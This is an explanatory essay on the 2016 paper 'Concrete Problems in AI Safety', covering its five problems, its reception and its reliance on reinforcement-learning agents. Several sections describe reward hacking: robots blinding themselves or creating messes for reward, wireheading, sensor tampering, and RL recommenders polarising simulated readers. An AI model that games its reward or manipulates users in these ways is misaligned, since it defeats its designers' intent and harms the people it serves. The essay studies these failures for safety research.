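# "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and its use of reinforcement-learning agents

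## What was the 2016 list of problems, and what did it ask of researchers?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research agenda on how machine-learning systems can cause unintended harm. Six researchers wrote the 29-page paper and posted it online on 21 June 2016. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. The paper lists Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory about half a year old.

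"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real-world AI system badly. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and attributes the harm to poor design rather than to malice in the machine. The paper focuses on five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. It aimed for problems "ready for experimentation today". Many of its examples involve a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns differently from the speech and image software that most people had encountered by 2016.

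### Learning from examples and learning by trial

Speech and image software came mostly from supervised learning. An engineer collects inputs with their correct outputs, such as recordings with transcripts, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the correct ones as closely as possible. Researchers call the measure of this match the objective function. Amodei gave examples in a podcast conversation with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, which Conn (2016) published in *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The measure might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, or the share of pictures an image classifier puts in the right class. For a program that plays the board game Go, it is the probability of winning.

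Reinforcement learning (RL) works without an answer key. An agent, which may be a robot or a program in a simulated world, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state, where the cycle starts again. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function, and it plays the part of the objective. The agent's own rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the total reward rises, and researchers usually discount that total, so that a reward soon counts for more than the same reward later:

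G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of G.

A robot stands in a corridor, with a crumb worth 1 point one step to its left and a coffee stain worth 2 points three steps to its right. All other steps earn nothing, and the run ends when the robot reaches either. With γ at 0.9, going left yields 1 and going right yields 0.9² × 2, or 1.62, so training will push the policy to the right. With γ at 0.5, the stain is worth only 0.5 and the robot should go left. The robot isn't given these values. It tries both directions many times, and its policy gradually shifts towards the one with the higher return. If there is a vase in the right-hand half of the corridor and the robot smashes it on the way to the stain,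 G is still 1.62 with γ at 0.9, because the reward function has no term for vases.

RL was an old subject in 2016, but its combination with deep neural networks was new and had produced startling results. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, trained networks to play dozens of Atari games using only the screen image and the score, and on many of the games they matched or beat a human tester. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human moves through supervised learning, and had then improved through RL by playing versions of itself. Games suit this method because a few lines of code can compute the score and losing does no harm. Amodei told Baum that he had become particularly interested in RL over the previous year. Google had just announced that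 it was using this kind of machine learning to control power in its data centres, and he thought the potential for mishaps, often mundane ones, grew once a system acted directly on physical things.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by where a design fails and illustrated each one with the same imaginary office-cleaning robot.

First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If the quickest route runs through a vase, the robot may break it. This is a negative side effect, meaning damage to something that the objective left out. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but an office holds thousands of other things that people want to keep intact, and nobody can list them all.

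In reward hacking, the agent earns reward without doing the intended job. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make new messes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not treat these behaviours as malfunctions, because both are correct solutions to the problem as the designer wrote it down. It compares the situation to a bug in the agent's favour, since from the agent's side a flaw in the reward function is simply part of how the environment works.

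Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when the objective is right but takes too long to evaluate often. The office's owner might want a result that would still please them after a few hours' close inspection. No one can spend a few hours on every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these differ from the real aim in the cases that matter. Amodei gave Baum the example of a robot that finds a concert ticket on the floor, which is rubbish if the concert was yesterday but valuable if it is tomorrow. A robot that asked about each object would never throw away a valuable ticket, but it would ask too many questions to be useful.

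The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right and easy to check, because the robot still has to learn. The first, safe exploration, is the problem of letting an agent try new things without causing serious harm. An agent has to experiment to find better ways of working, but some experiments end badly. A cleaning robot may benefit from trying several mopping strategies, for example, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

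Distributional shift occurs when the robot works somewhere unlike the place where it was trained. A robot trained on factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office or, having never encountered a pet, try to wash one with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives as much weight to misplaced confidence as to the error itself. Some of its authors had seen speech recognisers that worked well on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while reporting high confidence in the wrong words. In both of his interviews, Amodei gave the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He partly blamed training photographs that showed mostly white people, and he thought the software should at least have detected that the image was unfamiliar.

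The third class is looser than the other two. The abstract describes it as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process", which fits the mop and the outlet but not the robot that changes workplace after training. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, described it better the day after publication, as extrapolation from limited training data or the use of an inadequate model. Her description covers both problems and shows the similarity to scalable oversight, which she described as extrapolation from limited information about the objective.

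What the authors asked of other researchers was, above all, to run experiments. They sketched possible remedies for each problem, but they also proposed places to start, most of them small and cheap:

- For side effects, build a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past a number of vases, rearrange the vases for each run, and see whether the agent learns to avoid them without instructions to do so.
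- For reward hacking, build richer versions of the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and so appear to receive high reward.
- For scalable oversight, take a simple control task such as balancing a pole on a cart, show the agent its reward on a random 10% of runs, and measure whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees its reward.
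- For safe exploration, assemble a suite of simulated environments whose traps differ in kind but follow enough of a pattern that a careful agent could foresee them.
- For distributional shift, train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and get it to report its own uncertainty accurately on noisy and accented speech.

The first four call for an RL agent in a simulated world, and the fifth does not.

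### Between superintelligence and a scattered literature

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out during a dispute about the dangers of AI. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a book about machines far more capable than people and the possibility that they would destroy humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, had been giving similar warnings for longer. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had likened work on AI to "summoning the demon". On the day of the paper's release, MIT Technology Review reported that it had become fashionable in parts of Silicon Valley to ask whether machines might come to threaten human life.

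Many machine-learning researchers did not want to discuss long-term AI risk. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn watched all four of the White House's symposia on AI that summer and noticed that speakers often insisted only short-term issues deserved discussion, then brought up control, transparency and bias when describing their own research. The two sides also disagreed about what experts believed. Later that year, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, surveyed researchers on when superintelligence might arrive and concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had never asked them about threats. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited researchers in the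 field that question, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or catastrophically.

Amodei told Baum that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he thought that researchers who wanted to know how machine-learning systems go wrong should, for the time being, stick to the kinds of system people had already built. He was blunter a year later, in an interview that Wiblin (2017) published in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He said that people in AI safety discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) in terms of utility functions and incentives and left many assumptions unspoken, and that he did not find the result "actionable". Olah (2016) made a similar criticism in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*,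 which announced the paper on Google's research blog. He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative".

Amodei looked first in the machine-learning literature, where he found a fair amount of work on the problems he had in mind. But it was scattered across the field and often tied to one application. Much of it also came before neural networks transformed speech, vision and game playing over the previous three or four years. He wanted a single review that brought the work together and an agenda for extending it to the new systems. He also thought his colleagues were confused about what AI safety meant. They thought it was about machines rising up against their makers, or they feared that talking about it would encourage people who believed such things. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), many researchers had also wondered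 how much safety research anyone could do yet.

The paper itself supports Amodei's account, which helps because both interviews took place after publication and authors tend to remember their motives as tidier than they were. In discussing related efforts, Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying several of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", and added that MIRI and its Oxford counterpart had not focused much on modern machine learning. They also praised engineers who had formally verified the entire federal aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that such proofs are often infeasible for a neural network.

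Amodei thought the two literatures were linked because weak and powerful systems could have the same kind of fault. He told Wiblin that a video-game agent and an AGI with badly specified goals fail for the same reason, and that researchers can study the first now, then update their methods as systems improve. He admitted that this was a bet. The systems people eventually built might be different enough to make the early work irrelevant to safety, in which case he would have done some ordinary machine-learning research and lost little. The paper and Olah, one of its authors, also differed somewhat on how urgent the near-term problem was. Olah called the five problems "minor issues today", while the paper's conclusion describes small accidents in industrial and health systems as a very concrete threat, and only the risk of larger ones as hard to gauge.

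### How people received it

In late August 2016, Amodei told Baum that the reaction among journalists, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. He was describing the reception of his own paper, and some parts of his account hold up better than others.

Amodei said that the press had understood the paper as the work of serious engineers and had kept away from killer robots. Several outlets did report it soberly. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016) discussed it alongside work on safely interrupting AI systems, which DeepMind and Oxford researchers had announced barely two weeks earlier. Other outlets found it funny. Engadget's article was headlined *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016), and Gizmodo wondered why the researchers had picked a cleaning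 robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". Even the jokes depended on the writers having seen that the paper was about ordinary engineering failures, so Amodei was right that the press understood it, though he slightly overstated how seriously they took it.

Amodei's main evidence of AI researchers' views was a quote from Etzioni, a good choice because Etzioni had told GeekWire that existential risk from AI was "just way overblown". Amodei quoted him as saying that these were the right people asking the right questions. The original remark, in MIT Technology Review, continues, "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni liked the paper because its scenarios were specific enough for engineers to work on, while earlier warnings had been too vague. He thought it unclear whether the experiments would prove useful in practice. Amodei also said he had not yet met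 anyone who thought nobody should work on such problems, though he allowed that such people might exist. Baum suspected that indifference was a more likely obstacle than opposition. He remembered raising social questions with fellow engineers, who listened and then told him to get back to work.

In October 2016, a few months after the paper appeared, the White House published a report on AI that discussed the open problems on the paper's list, according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

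People concerned with long-term risk welcomed the paper from the first day, and some had ties to its authors. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, was "very excited about this paper", and disclosed that four of its six authors were friends and technical advisors of the project. The authors thank him in their acknowledgements, along with Krakovna for detailed feedback, and they credit a Future of Life Institute grant with supporting Christiano. Amodei reported one disagreement with this group, which he called tactical. He was glad that someone was thinking about the extreme scenarios, but he trusted more in testing a problem on a real system, seeing which part of it turned up, and trying again. Krakovna welcomed the agenda largely for what it offered reinforcement learning (RL), which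 she called "currently the most promising framework for building artificial agents". She thought this made it especially important to work out how to make RL safe.

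## How much of the paper is about reinforcement learning?

Readers often remember the 2016 list as a list about RL. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, introduces the five problems as challenges to using RL agents in the real world. It illustrates them with a delivery robot that might spill coffee on the carpet, or throw all its mail in the rubbish so that none remains undelivered. OpenAI and Google, the laboratories behind the paper, described it differently. OpenAI presented four of the five problems as questions about agents and their rewards, and discussed image classifiers only for distributional shift. On Google's blog a day later, Olah wrote about "an AI system" and never mentioned RL, although he kept the cleaning robot and the term "reward function".

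"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" emphasizes reinforcement learning (RL) but also covers other kinds of machine learning. Amodei and colleagues wrote that some of their problems "only make sense in the context of RL", and that others, such as distributional shift and scalable oversight, become more complicated in RL. They said they would discuss either RL agents or supervised learning systems, and expected similar issues in other kinds of AI. Their conclusion describes the subject as accidents in machine-learning systems "and particularly reinforcement learning agents". They also listed three trends that could make accidents worse: the growing promise of RL, more complex environments and greater autonomy. But they acknowledged that accidents can happen without any of these trends.

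### Counting the examples

Neither the paper nor the announcements contain a count of examples, so the one below comes from a fresh reading of the text. Its last column is a judgement that the authors might dispute.

| Problem | Main illustration | Proposed experiment | Examples without RL | Can one state it without RL? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A robot breaks a vase while moving a box | An agent moves a block among vases | None | Mostly, if the system's output changes something in the world |
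| Reward hacking | A robot closes its eyes so as to see no mess | An agent faces "delusion boxes" that distort its perception | Advertisement placement; an evolved circuit | Yes |
| Scalable oversight | A robot learns from cheap signs that an office is clean | An agent balances a pole or plays Atari games with most rewards hidden | Weak supervision of text extraction | Yes, but RL makes it harder |
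| Safe exploration | A robot tries a wet mop in an electrical outlet | An agent learns in a suite of hazardous toy worlds | None | No, because it needs a system that acts while it learns |
| Distributional shift | A robot uses factory chemicals in an office | A speech recogniser reports when it is uncertain | Speech recognition; medical classification; offensive text from a language model | Yes, but RL makes it harder |

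Four of the five experiments are RL experiments, as are their follow-ups. After the toy world of vases, Amodei and colleagues wanted to try real environments, where side effects would be more varied, and to see whether any method that kept the agent from breaking vases also worked in completely new applications. Experimenters can add a delusion box to any RL environment, but Amodei and colleagues preferred environments where one arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can change what it sees by bending the light around itself.

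The oversight experiment would move on from balancing a pole to playing Atari games. The agent could choose when to ask for its score, such as on frames where an enemy ship blows up, and might learn the game from a handful of requests. If that worked, people could supply the rewards themselves for a robot learning to walk.

The speech experiment, which tests whether a recogniser's confidence estimates are accurate, is mainly supervised. Amodei and colleagues suggested similar tests for image recognition and for programs that classify text as favourable or hostile. At the end they added an RL variant, in which an agent interprets speech as part of a larger task and decides what to do when it detects that it may have misheard.

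The paper has six main examples without RL. Agents of one sort or another supply about two dozen, depending on how finely one divides them, and the office robot accounts for many of these. So the common impression is right about the proportions. It is wrong about the range, because the six come from quite different technologies:

- An advertising system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which wins them more clicks and so still larger type, until a brief burst of popularity has become permanent.
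- A genetic algorithm, which generates many designs, keeps those that score best and varies them, had the task of producing a circuit that keeps time. The circuit it arrived at was a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.
- A speech recogniser is confidently wrong about noisy recordings.
- A medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no one thinks to check it.
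- A language model writes offensive text that it rates as unproblematic.
- A programmer who can't label every sentence for a text-processing system gives it rough hints instead, such as the fact that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

The first five of these are failures, and the last is a remedy. Three of the six come from the discussion of distributional shift, two from reward hacking and one from oversight. The discussion of side effects has none, and neither does the discussion of safe exploration, unless one counts the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and wonders whether to buy a tiger or a book about them.

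### What each problem needs

Counting examples shows how the paper illustrates a problem, but not whether the problem requires RL. Being able to describe a problem in RL terms doesn't show much either, because by that standard everything in the paper is about RL. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) points out that learning from a fixed set of data is a special case of RL. An image classifier, for example, is an agent whose every run lasts one step. The picture is the state, the label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

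A stricter test is whether the problem remains when the system's actions don't affect what it encounters next. The classifier's label doesn't affect the next picture, but when the robot turns left, it changes what it sees and can reach. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* relies on this stricter comparison when it argues that the failures of today's AI agents are instances of problems RL researchers have studied for decades. Such agents pursue long-term goals, and their actions have delayed consequences.

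The problem of safe exploration doesn't arise for a system that learns from fixed data. An agent explores when it takes an action that looks worse than the best one it knows, to find out what that action does. Under one common rule, the agent acts at random on a small share of its moves, regardless of danger. A speech recogniser learning from a fixed set of recordings makes no such choices, and it can't injure anyone by processing a recording.

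Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, broadened safe exploration further, defining it as limiting the harm that comes from an algorithm's learning process, including the collection of its training examples. They applied it to self-driving cars. Uber sent test drivers out to log thousands of miles of data for its models, and on 18 March 2018 one of its cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Safe exploration in this sense doesn't require RL, since the software could learn from the logged miles afterwards by any method. It still requires someone to act in order to learn, as Uber did when it collected data on public roads and put other people there at risk.

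Scalable oversight and distributional shift would still be problems without reinforcement learning (RL), though RL makes both harder. Amodei and colleagues defined distributional shift without mentioning agents, actions or rewards. In their definition, a model learns from data with one distribution, p₀, and is then applied to data with another, p*. It should still perform well often, and it should detect when it is performing badly. Most of the remedies they reviewed come from statistics and econometrics.

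An agent adds two complications. It can act on a mistake, as when a program controlling a power grid wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity and overloads the lines. It can also seek information it lacks, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it can't hear clearly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described this second possibility as almost unexplored in 2016.

The oversight problem also extends beyond reinforcement learning, because careful human judgement is scarce for anyone who trains a model on labels. One existing response was to give the model hints, such as that a sentence contains at least one noun on average. These methods usually assume that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. An agent's experience breaks this assumption because each action influences what comes next, and Amodei and colleagues presented extending the methods to agents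 as future work.

Raji and Dobbe described a case that didn't involve RL, IBM's Watson system for cancer care, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system relied on official guidelines and journal articles, which were a poor substitute for data on what happens to patients. The case only loosely matches the problem in the 2016 paper, since the obstacle was access to records more than the cost of a doctor's judgement, but both involve using a signal that is easy to get in place of the one that matters.

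Reward hacking requires only a measure of success that differs from what the designer wanted and some process that pushes the measure up. The genetic algorithm that built a radio was such a process, although it had no policy and received no reward in the RL sense. Still, RL may be unusually good at finding loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and describes models trained with RL as "exceptionally prone" to exploiting their objectives. The accounts are striking anecdotes, and the paper doesn't measure how often each method goes wrong, so it supports the claim but doesn't show how much more prone RL is.

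Much of the problem of side effects is equally general. An objective that covers one aspect of the world assigns no value to the others, whatever method optimises it. Amodei and colleagues compared side effects to externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on outsiders. But a system can break a vase only by acting on its surroundings, and one of their proposed remedies compares the future under the agent's policy with the future if the agent had stayed passive.

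Raji and Dobbe describe Netflix's public contest to improve the accuracy of its recommendations as a case of side effects. The objective was accuracy and didn't account for privacy, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. The harm came from the company's decision to release data, not from anything the finished model did, so the case falls outside the 2016 definition of an accident.

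"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that some of its problems make sense only with reinforcement learning, which seems too strong. It doesn't specify which ones, and safe exploration is the only one of the five that clearly qualifies. Parts of others also qualify, such as the case of a robot that tampers with the sensor counting its score. The conclusion's phrase "particularly reinforcement learning agents" describes the experiments accurately, but the problems less so.

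### Reward hacking in a recommender system

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, usually had limited potential to cause harm. Software that picks videos and articles for people online also only recommends, and it is a good case for seeing what happens to reward hacking without RL.

A simple recommender is a supervised model. It learns from past records how likely a given person is to click on a given item, and it puts the most likely items at the top. Suppose that of every hundred people who see a video with a lurid title, 30 click on it and 3 are glad they did, while a plainer video gets 15 clicks and pleases 12 people. The model ranks the lurid video first because the designer, who wanted satisfied viewers, had it rank items by predicted clicks. This can happen even when the predictions are perfectly accurate, and the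 model does no exploration or planning.

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) lists clickbait among the first recognised cases of a recommender working against its purpose. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Covington and Adams described YouTube's system, in which one neural network selects candidate videos and a second ranks them. They reported, in a passage reproduced in a 2016 blog summary of the same name, that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people didn't finish. They preferred watch time, but conceded that they rarely observed satisfaction itself. Yahoo and Facebook turned to the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Most large systems later used separate classifiers trained on examples of clickbait that people had labelled, because the simple measures missed too much.

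Several of the causes that the 2016 paper gave for reward hacking also apply to recommender systems. The true goal is only partly visible, and the substitute measure stops tracking it once a system optimises hard for that measure. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang and Zhang, 2020) warns of a feedback loop like the one in the 2016 paper's advertising example, in which a model that learns from misleading clicks recommends the same poor items more often and so attracts more misleading clicks. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) uses a theoretical model of a platform where most people like popular material and a minority prefer something niche, and finds that optimising for engagement can leave users much worse off.

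The cleaning robot learns by trial and error that closing its eyes increases its reward. With the click model, the people who write the titles do the experimenting and keep whatever works, so the system itself plays no part in the cheating. The model also can't interfere with the click counter, and nothing leads it to give up clicks today for more next month.

An RL recommender does have such a reason. Suppose a balanced article has a 0.5 chance of a click every day. A provocative article has only a 0.4 chance today, but it hardens the reader's opinions, so partisan articles have a 0.8 chance on every later day. The click model shows the balanced article because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. An RL agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 shows the provocative article because its discounted total is 0.4 + 7.2 = 7.6, compared with 5 for the balanced one.

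*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) named this behaviour user tampering and tested for it with simulated readers of political content. A standard RL algorithm consistently learned to polarise the readers with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more reliable. Kasirzadeh and Evans had designed the readers so that their opinions could shift this way, so the simulation shows that RL will exploit such a weakness where it exists, but not how strong the weakness is in real people. The two kinds of recommender also aren't entirely distinct. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite earlier work by Krueger and colleagues, who studied similar shifts in a system's audience under population-based training, which trains many models side by side and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger.

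## Why did the authors use reinforcement-learning agents?

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment with an RL agent for each of the five problems, even though most of the problems can arise without RL. For distributional shift, they first proposed a test of speech recognisers. Their reason for using RL affects how useful the list should remain if the technology changes. If they expected advanced AI to be an RL agent, the list depends partly on that forecast and is less useful wherever the forecast is wrong. If they used RL because it made experiments easy, other researchers can study the same problems in a different kind of system.

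There are four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different about what the authors would write and do:

- The authors believed that advanced AI would be an RL agent. They would then argue for RL over other routes, give supervised learning little room, and hold to this view in later years.
- They inherited an older picture of AI as a machine that maximises an objective. Agents and rewards would then dominate the problems that came from writing about superintelligence and matter less in those that came from engineering.
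- RL was convenient. A simulator costs little, computes the true reward exactly and gives quick results. RL would then appear mainly in the experiments, and the authors would move to other systems once those became easier to study.
- They wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers in their own vocabulary. They would then choose the terms this audience used most and avoid anything that depended on superintelligence.

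More than one of these can be true, and six authors need not have shared a motive.

### Evidence in the paper

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they would focus "for concreteness" on RL agents or supervised learning systems, which they considered sufficient to illustrate the issues they had in mind. They used the same phrase to introduce the cleaning robot and to set up the notation for distributional shift. Since they used it each time to introduce an illustration, they probably did not think that only one kind of machine mattered.

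"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists the growing promise of RL as the first of three trends, and in places it describes "advanced RL systems" and "next generation RL systems" as things to prepare for. The authors made a modest forecast that engineers would use RL more, and they worried because an RL agent is so closely entangled with its surroundings. They did not claim that RL was the most likely route to human-level AI.

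The older picture of AI as a maximising machine influenced the paper more visibly. The paper mainly separates problems with right objectives from problems with wrong ones, which lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For side effects, Amodei and colleagues cited an informal discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They called reward hacking a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and noted that work on it had so far been mostly theoretical. For safe exploration and distributional shift, by contrast, they reviewed a sizable technical literature. Amodei made a similar distinction a year later, when he told Wiblin that the problems with objectives and supervision were the "classical AI safety type problems" and that the rest were more technical.

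We would expect this pattern if "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" inherited its picture of AI from earlier writers such as Bostrom, but it is weaker evidence of that than it looks. RL defines an agent mathematically as something that maximises reward, so someone who had read an RL textbook and nothing by Bostrom could have arrived at the same division.

The design of the experiments supports the view that the paper used reinforcement-learning agents for convenience. To study scalable oversight, an experimenter hides 90% of the rewards from the agent and then scores it on all of its runs. This requires the true reward for every run, which a simulator can provide. An office's owner could not, because a considered opinion is impractical to collect after every run. Amodei and colleagues recommended starting with pole-balancing because its reward is so simple that success "should be quite likely".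 For side effects, they suggested borrowing simulated worlds with lava flows, rooms and keys that other researchers had described.

The wish to persuade other researchers explains why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" moved from utility functions to machine learning, but not why it went further and focused on RL. The authors wanted to state the risk in terms of ordinary machine learning, and they cited critics who found talk of superintelligence imprecise. But RL was a minority interest. Amodei told Wiblin that a focus on RL set OpenAI and DeepMind apart from other institutions, which were mostly doing supervised learning. A paper that aimed only to win over the average researcher would have used mostly supervised-learning examples, such as image classifiers.

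It might also explain that step if the authors had a narrower audience in mind. Many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet, and he said he had been trying to change their minds with the paper. But he joined OpenAI about a month after publication, so they were probably not the readers he first pictured.

### Amodei's route from speech to agents

In the conversation that Conn published, Amodei traced his concern about safety to speech recognisers. He had helped lead the development of one, Deep Speech 2, at Baidu. He told Wiblin that a network could learn from 10,000 hours of American speech, transcribe Americans perfectly and then do terribly with a British or Indian speaker. Engineers could fix that by collecting recordings of more accents. But it bothered him that the failures were silent and seemed random, and that engineers were starting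 to use similar networks in cars and drones. He wanted principles that would give at least statistical guarantees, so that engineers would not have to patch systems one at a time.

This story involves no agent or reward. Amodei's interest in RL came later and was only about a year old in August 2016. This order of events counts against the idea that the list came from a theory about RL and human-level AI. It fits better with the list coming partly from engineering and partly from older worries about objectives.

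Amodei called the cleaning robot a "parable", meant to illustrate how subtle people's preferences can be rather than to forecast what would happen. When Baum doubted that it would be hard to teach a machine which objects to throw away, Amodei said he was optimistic about that case.

Dario Amodei's most direct statement about RL comes from his July 2017 interview with Rob Wiblin. He wanted safety principles that would hold for both weak and powerful systems, and he offered RL as a model of that generality. The same framework covers a program that walks across a grid, a program that plays Go and perhaps a system as intelligent as a person. He then added, "I probably wouldn't literally use reinforcement learning". The transcript has many errors, and he may have said "it" rather than "I", which would make the remark about how such a system would work rather than about his own choice of method.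 On either reading, he wasn't predicting that human-level AI would be an RL agent.

He did predict that it would involve some kind of machine learning. He was "quite sure" that a system built purely from logical rules would fail, because sights and sounds are too fuzzy for rules to capture. He could imagine neural networks guiding formal reasoning, and mentioned researchers who were using networks to choose the next lemma in a mathematical proof.

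Amodei's concern with rewards extended beyond RL. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the programmer Jeff Kaufman summarised Amodei's view that an intelligent system makes predictions, acts on them and pursues complex goals. Researchers had worked mostly on prediction and action, because many hard problems have goals that are easy to state, such as recognising handwriting or winning at Go. Amodei feared that they would reach AGI with too little practice in specifying complicated goals. Handwriting recognition is a supervised task, so he evidently saw this gap in supervised learning as well as RL.

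Part of Amodei's testimony points the other way. He named OpenAI and DeepMind as the organisations most focused on RL and said they probably also spent the most time thinking about AGI, but he didn't say that either interest had led to the other. Schulman, an RL specialist, was already at OpenAI when the paper came out. Half of the authors, however, were at Google Brain, which Amodei described as more decentralised and working on a wider set of topics.

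### The Universe project

OpenAI's Universe project gives a good idea of what Amodei hoped to get from RL. Universe, released in December 2016, was a software platform that let an agent use a computer much as a person does. The agent received the pixels of a web browser through VNC, a protocol for operating one computer from another. In principle, the agent could play thousands of small online games and navigate websites, while DeepMind's earlier agents had played only a few dozen Atari games.

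Amodei worked on the machine-learning side of Universe and told Wiblin that he had been "really excited" about it as a testbed for safety. With a hundred racing games, a researcher could study distributional shift on a small scale by training an agent on one game, moving it to another and seeing how it misbehaved. Universe also gave agents a large space to explore and a wide range of actions, so researchers could study problems that hardly arise in a toy world. One of its boat-racing games gave Amodei an example of reward hacking.

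By July 2017 OpenAI was putting less emphasis on Universe. An ordinary simulator stays paused until the agent picks an action, but a game in a browser keeps running while the agent chooses. OpenAI trained with many copies of the agent at once, and Amodei said that connecting through the browser forced them to run out of sync with one another. The learning algorithms performed poorly as a result, for reasons the team worked out only later. OpenAI was moving to a synchronous version of the same idea, and Amodei described Universe as a good first attempt that was "a little bit ahead of its time".

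The project partly supports the explanation that the authors chose RL agents for convenience. Amodei valued RL environments because he could deliberately produce several of the paper's problems in them. But RL was convenient only in simple environments, such as one where the agent balances a pole on a cart. It became difficult once OpenAI tried to build the kind of varied environment in which the authors expected the worst accidents.

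### Steinhardt, Christiano and the case for assuming RL

Amodei and colleagues credited informal writing by two of the authors as inspiration for parts of the paper. One source was Steinhardt's 2015 essay on long-term and short-term challenges in making AI safe. They cited it for the point, which doesn't depend on RL, that a system can produce results its designer never intended in almost any engineering discipline, though this may be particularly important in AI.

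The other source was Christiano's blog, *AI Control*. The paper's discussion of scalable oversight "draws heavily" on one of his essays, about agents that see their reward only some of the time. In another essay, which survives as Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano explained why safety researchers should work with RL, a term he used so broadly that it included supervised learning. He argued that researchers should assume people can train a system to do a specific task well if they can give it feedback on its performance, and that researchers should not rely on strong assumptions about how the system represents the world internally.

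Christiano argued against the expectation, shared by many AI researchers, that progress in unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels or rewards, would give machines the same concepts that people use. Machines would then correctly understand instructions given in ordinary language. Christiano gave the example of a system that recognises which scenes contain people. If it learns to reproduce a person's labels, a more sophisticated version will reproduce them more faithfully, including the mistakes. Optimists hoped that an unsupervised system would learn which scenes really contained people, and so correctly classify the scenes the labeller got wrong. Christiano thought the difference would matter more for messier concepts such as "good".

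He gave three reasons for his advice:

- Nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, so specific assumptions about it were likely to be wrong.
- Researchers could understand existing techniques and run experiments on them, and this work would be especially useful if AI control became important surprisingly soon.
- Even if unsupervised learning came to dominate, RL might survive as one component among many. Or a system might learn its representations without supervision and then need supervised fine-tuning before it did anything useful.

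The last of these has held up best, since developers went on to build language models in much that way.

Christiano described his advice as "a methodological claim" and "not a strong prediction about the future of machine learning". He expected unsupervised learning to improve significantly before control became a serious problem. His position doesn't quite fit any of the four explanations. It resembles convenience, because existing techniques allow experiments, but it is also a kind of caution, because he preferred to plan for machines that do only what their feedback rewards rather than count on their sharing human concepts. He conceded that the argument has a weak point. He called the optimists' view "a very reasonable hypothesis" and treated the opinions of AI researchers as important evidence for it. If the optimists were right, much of the work on feedback would be unnecessary.

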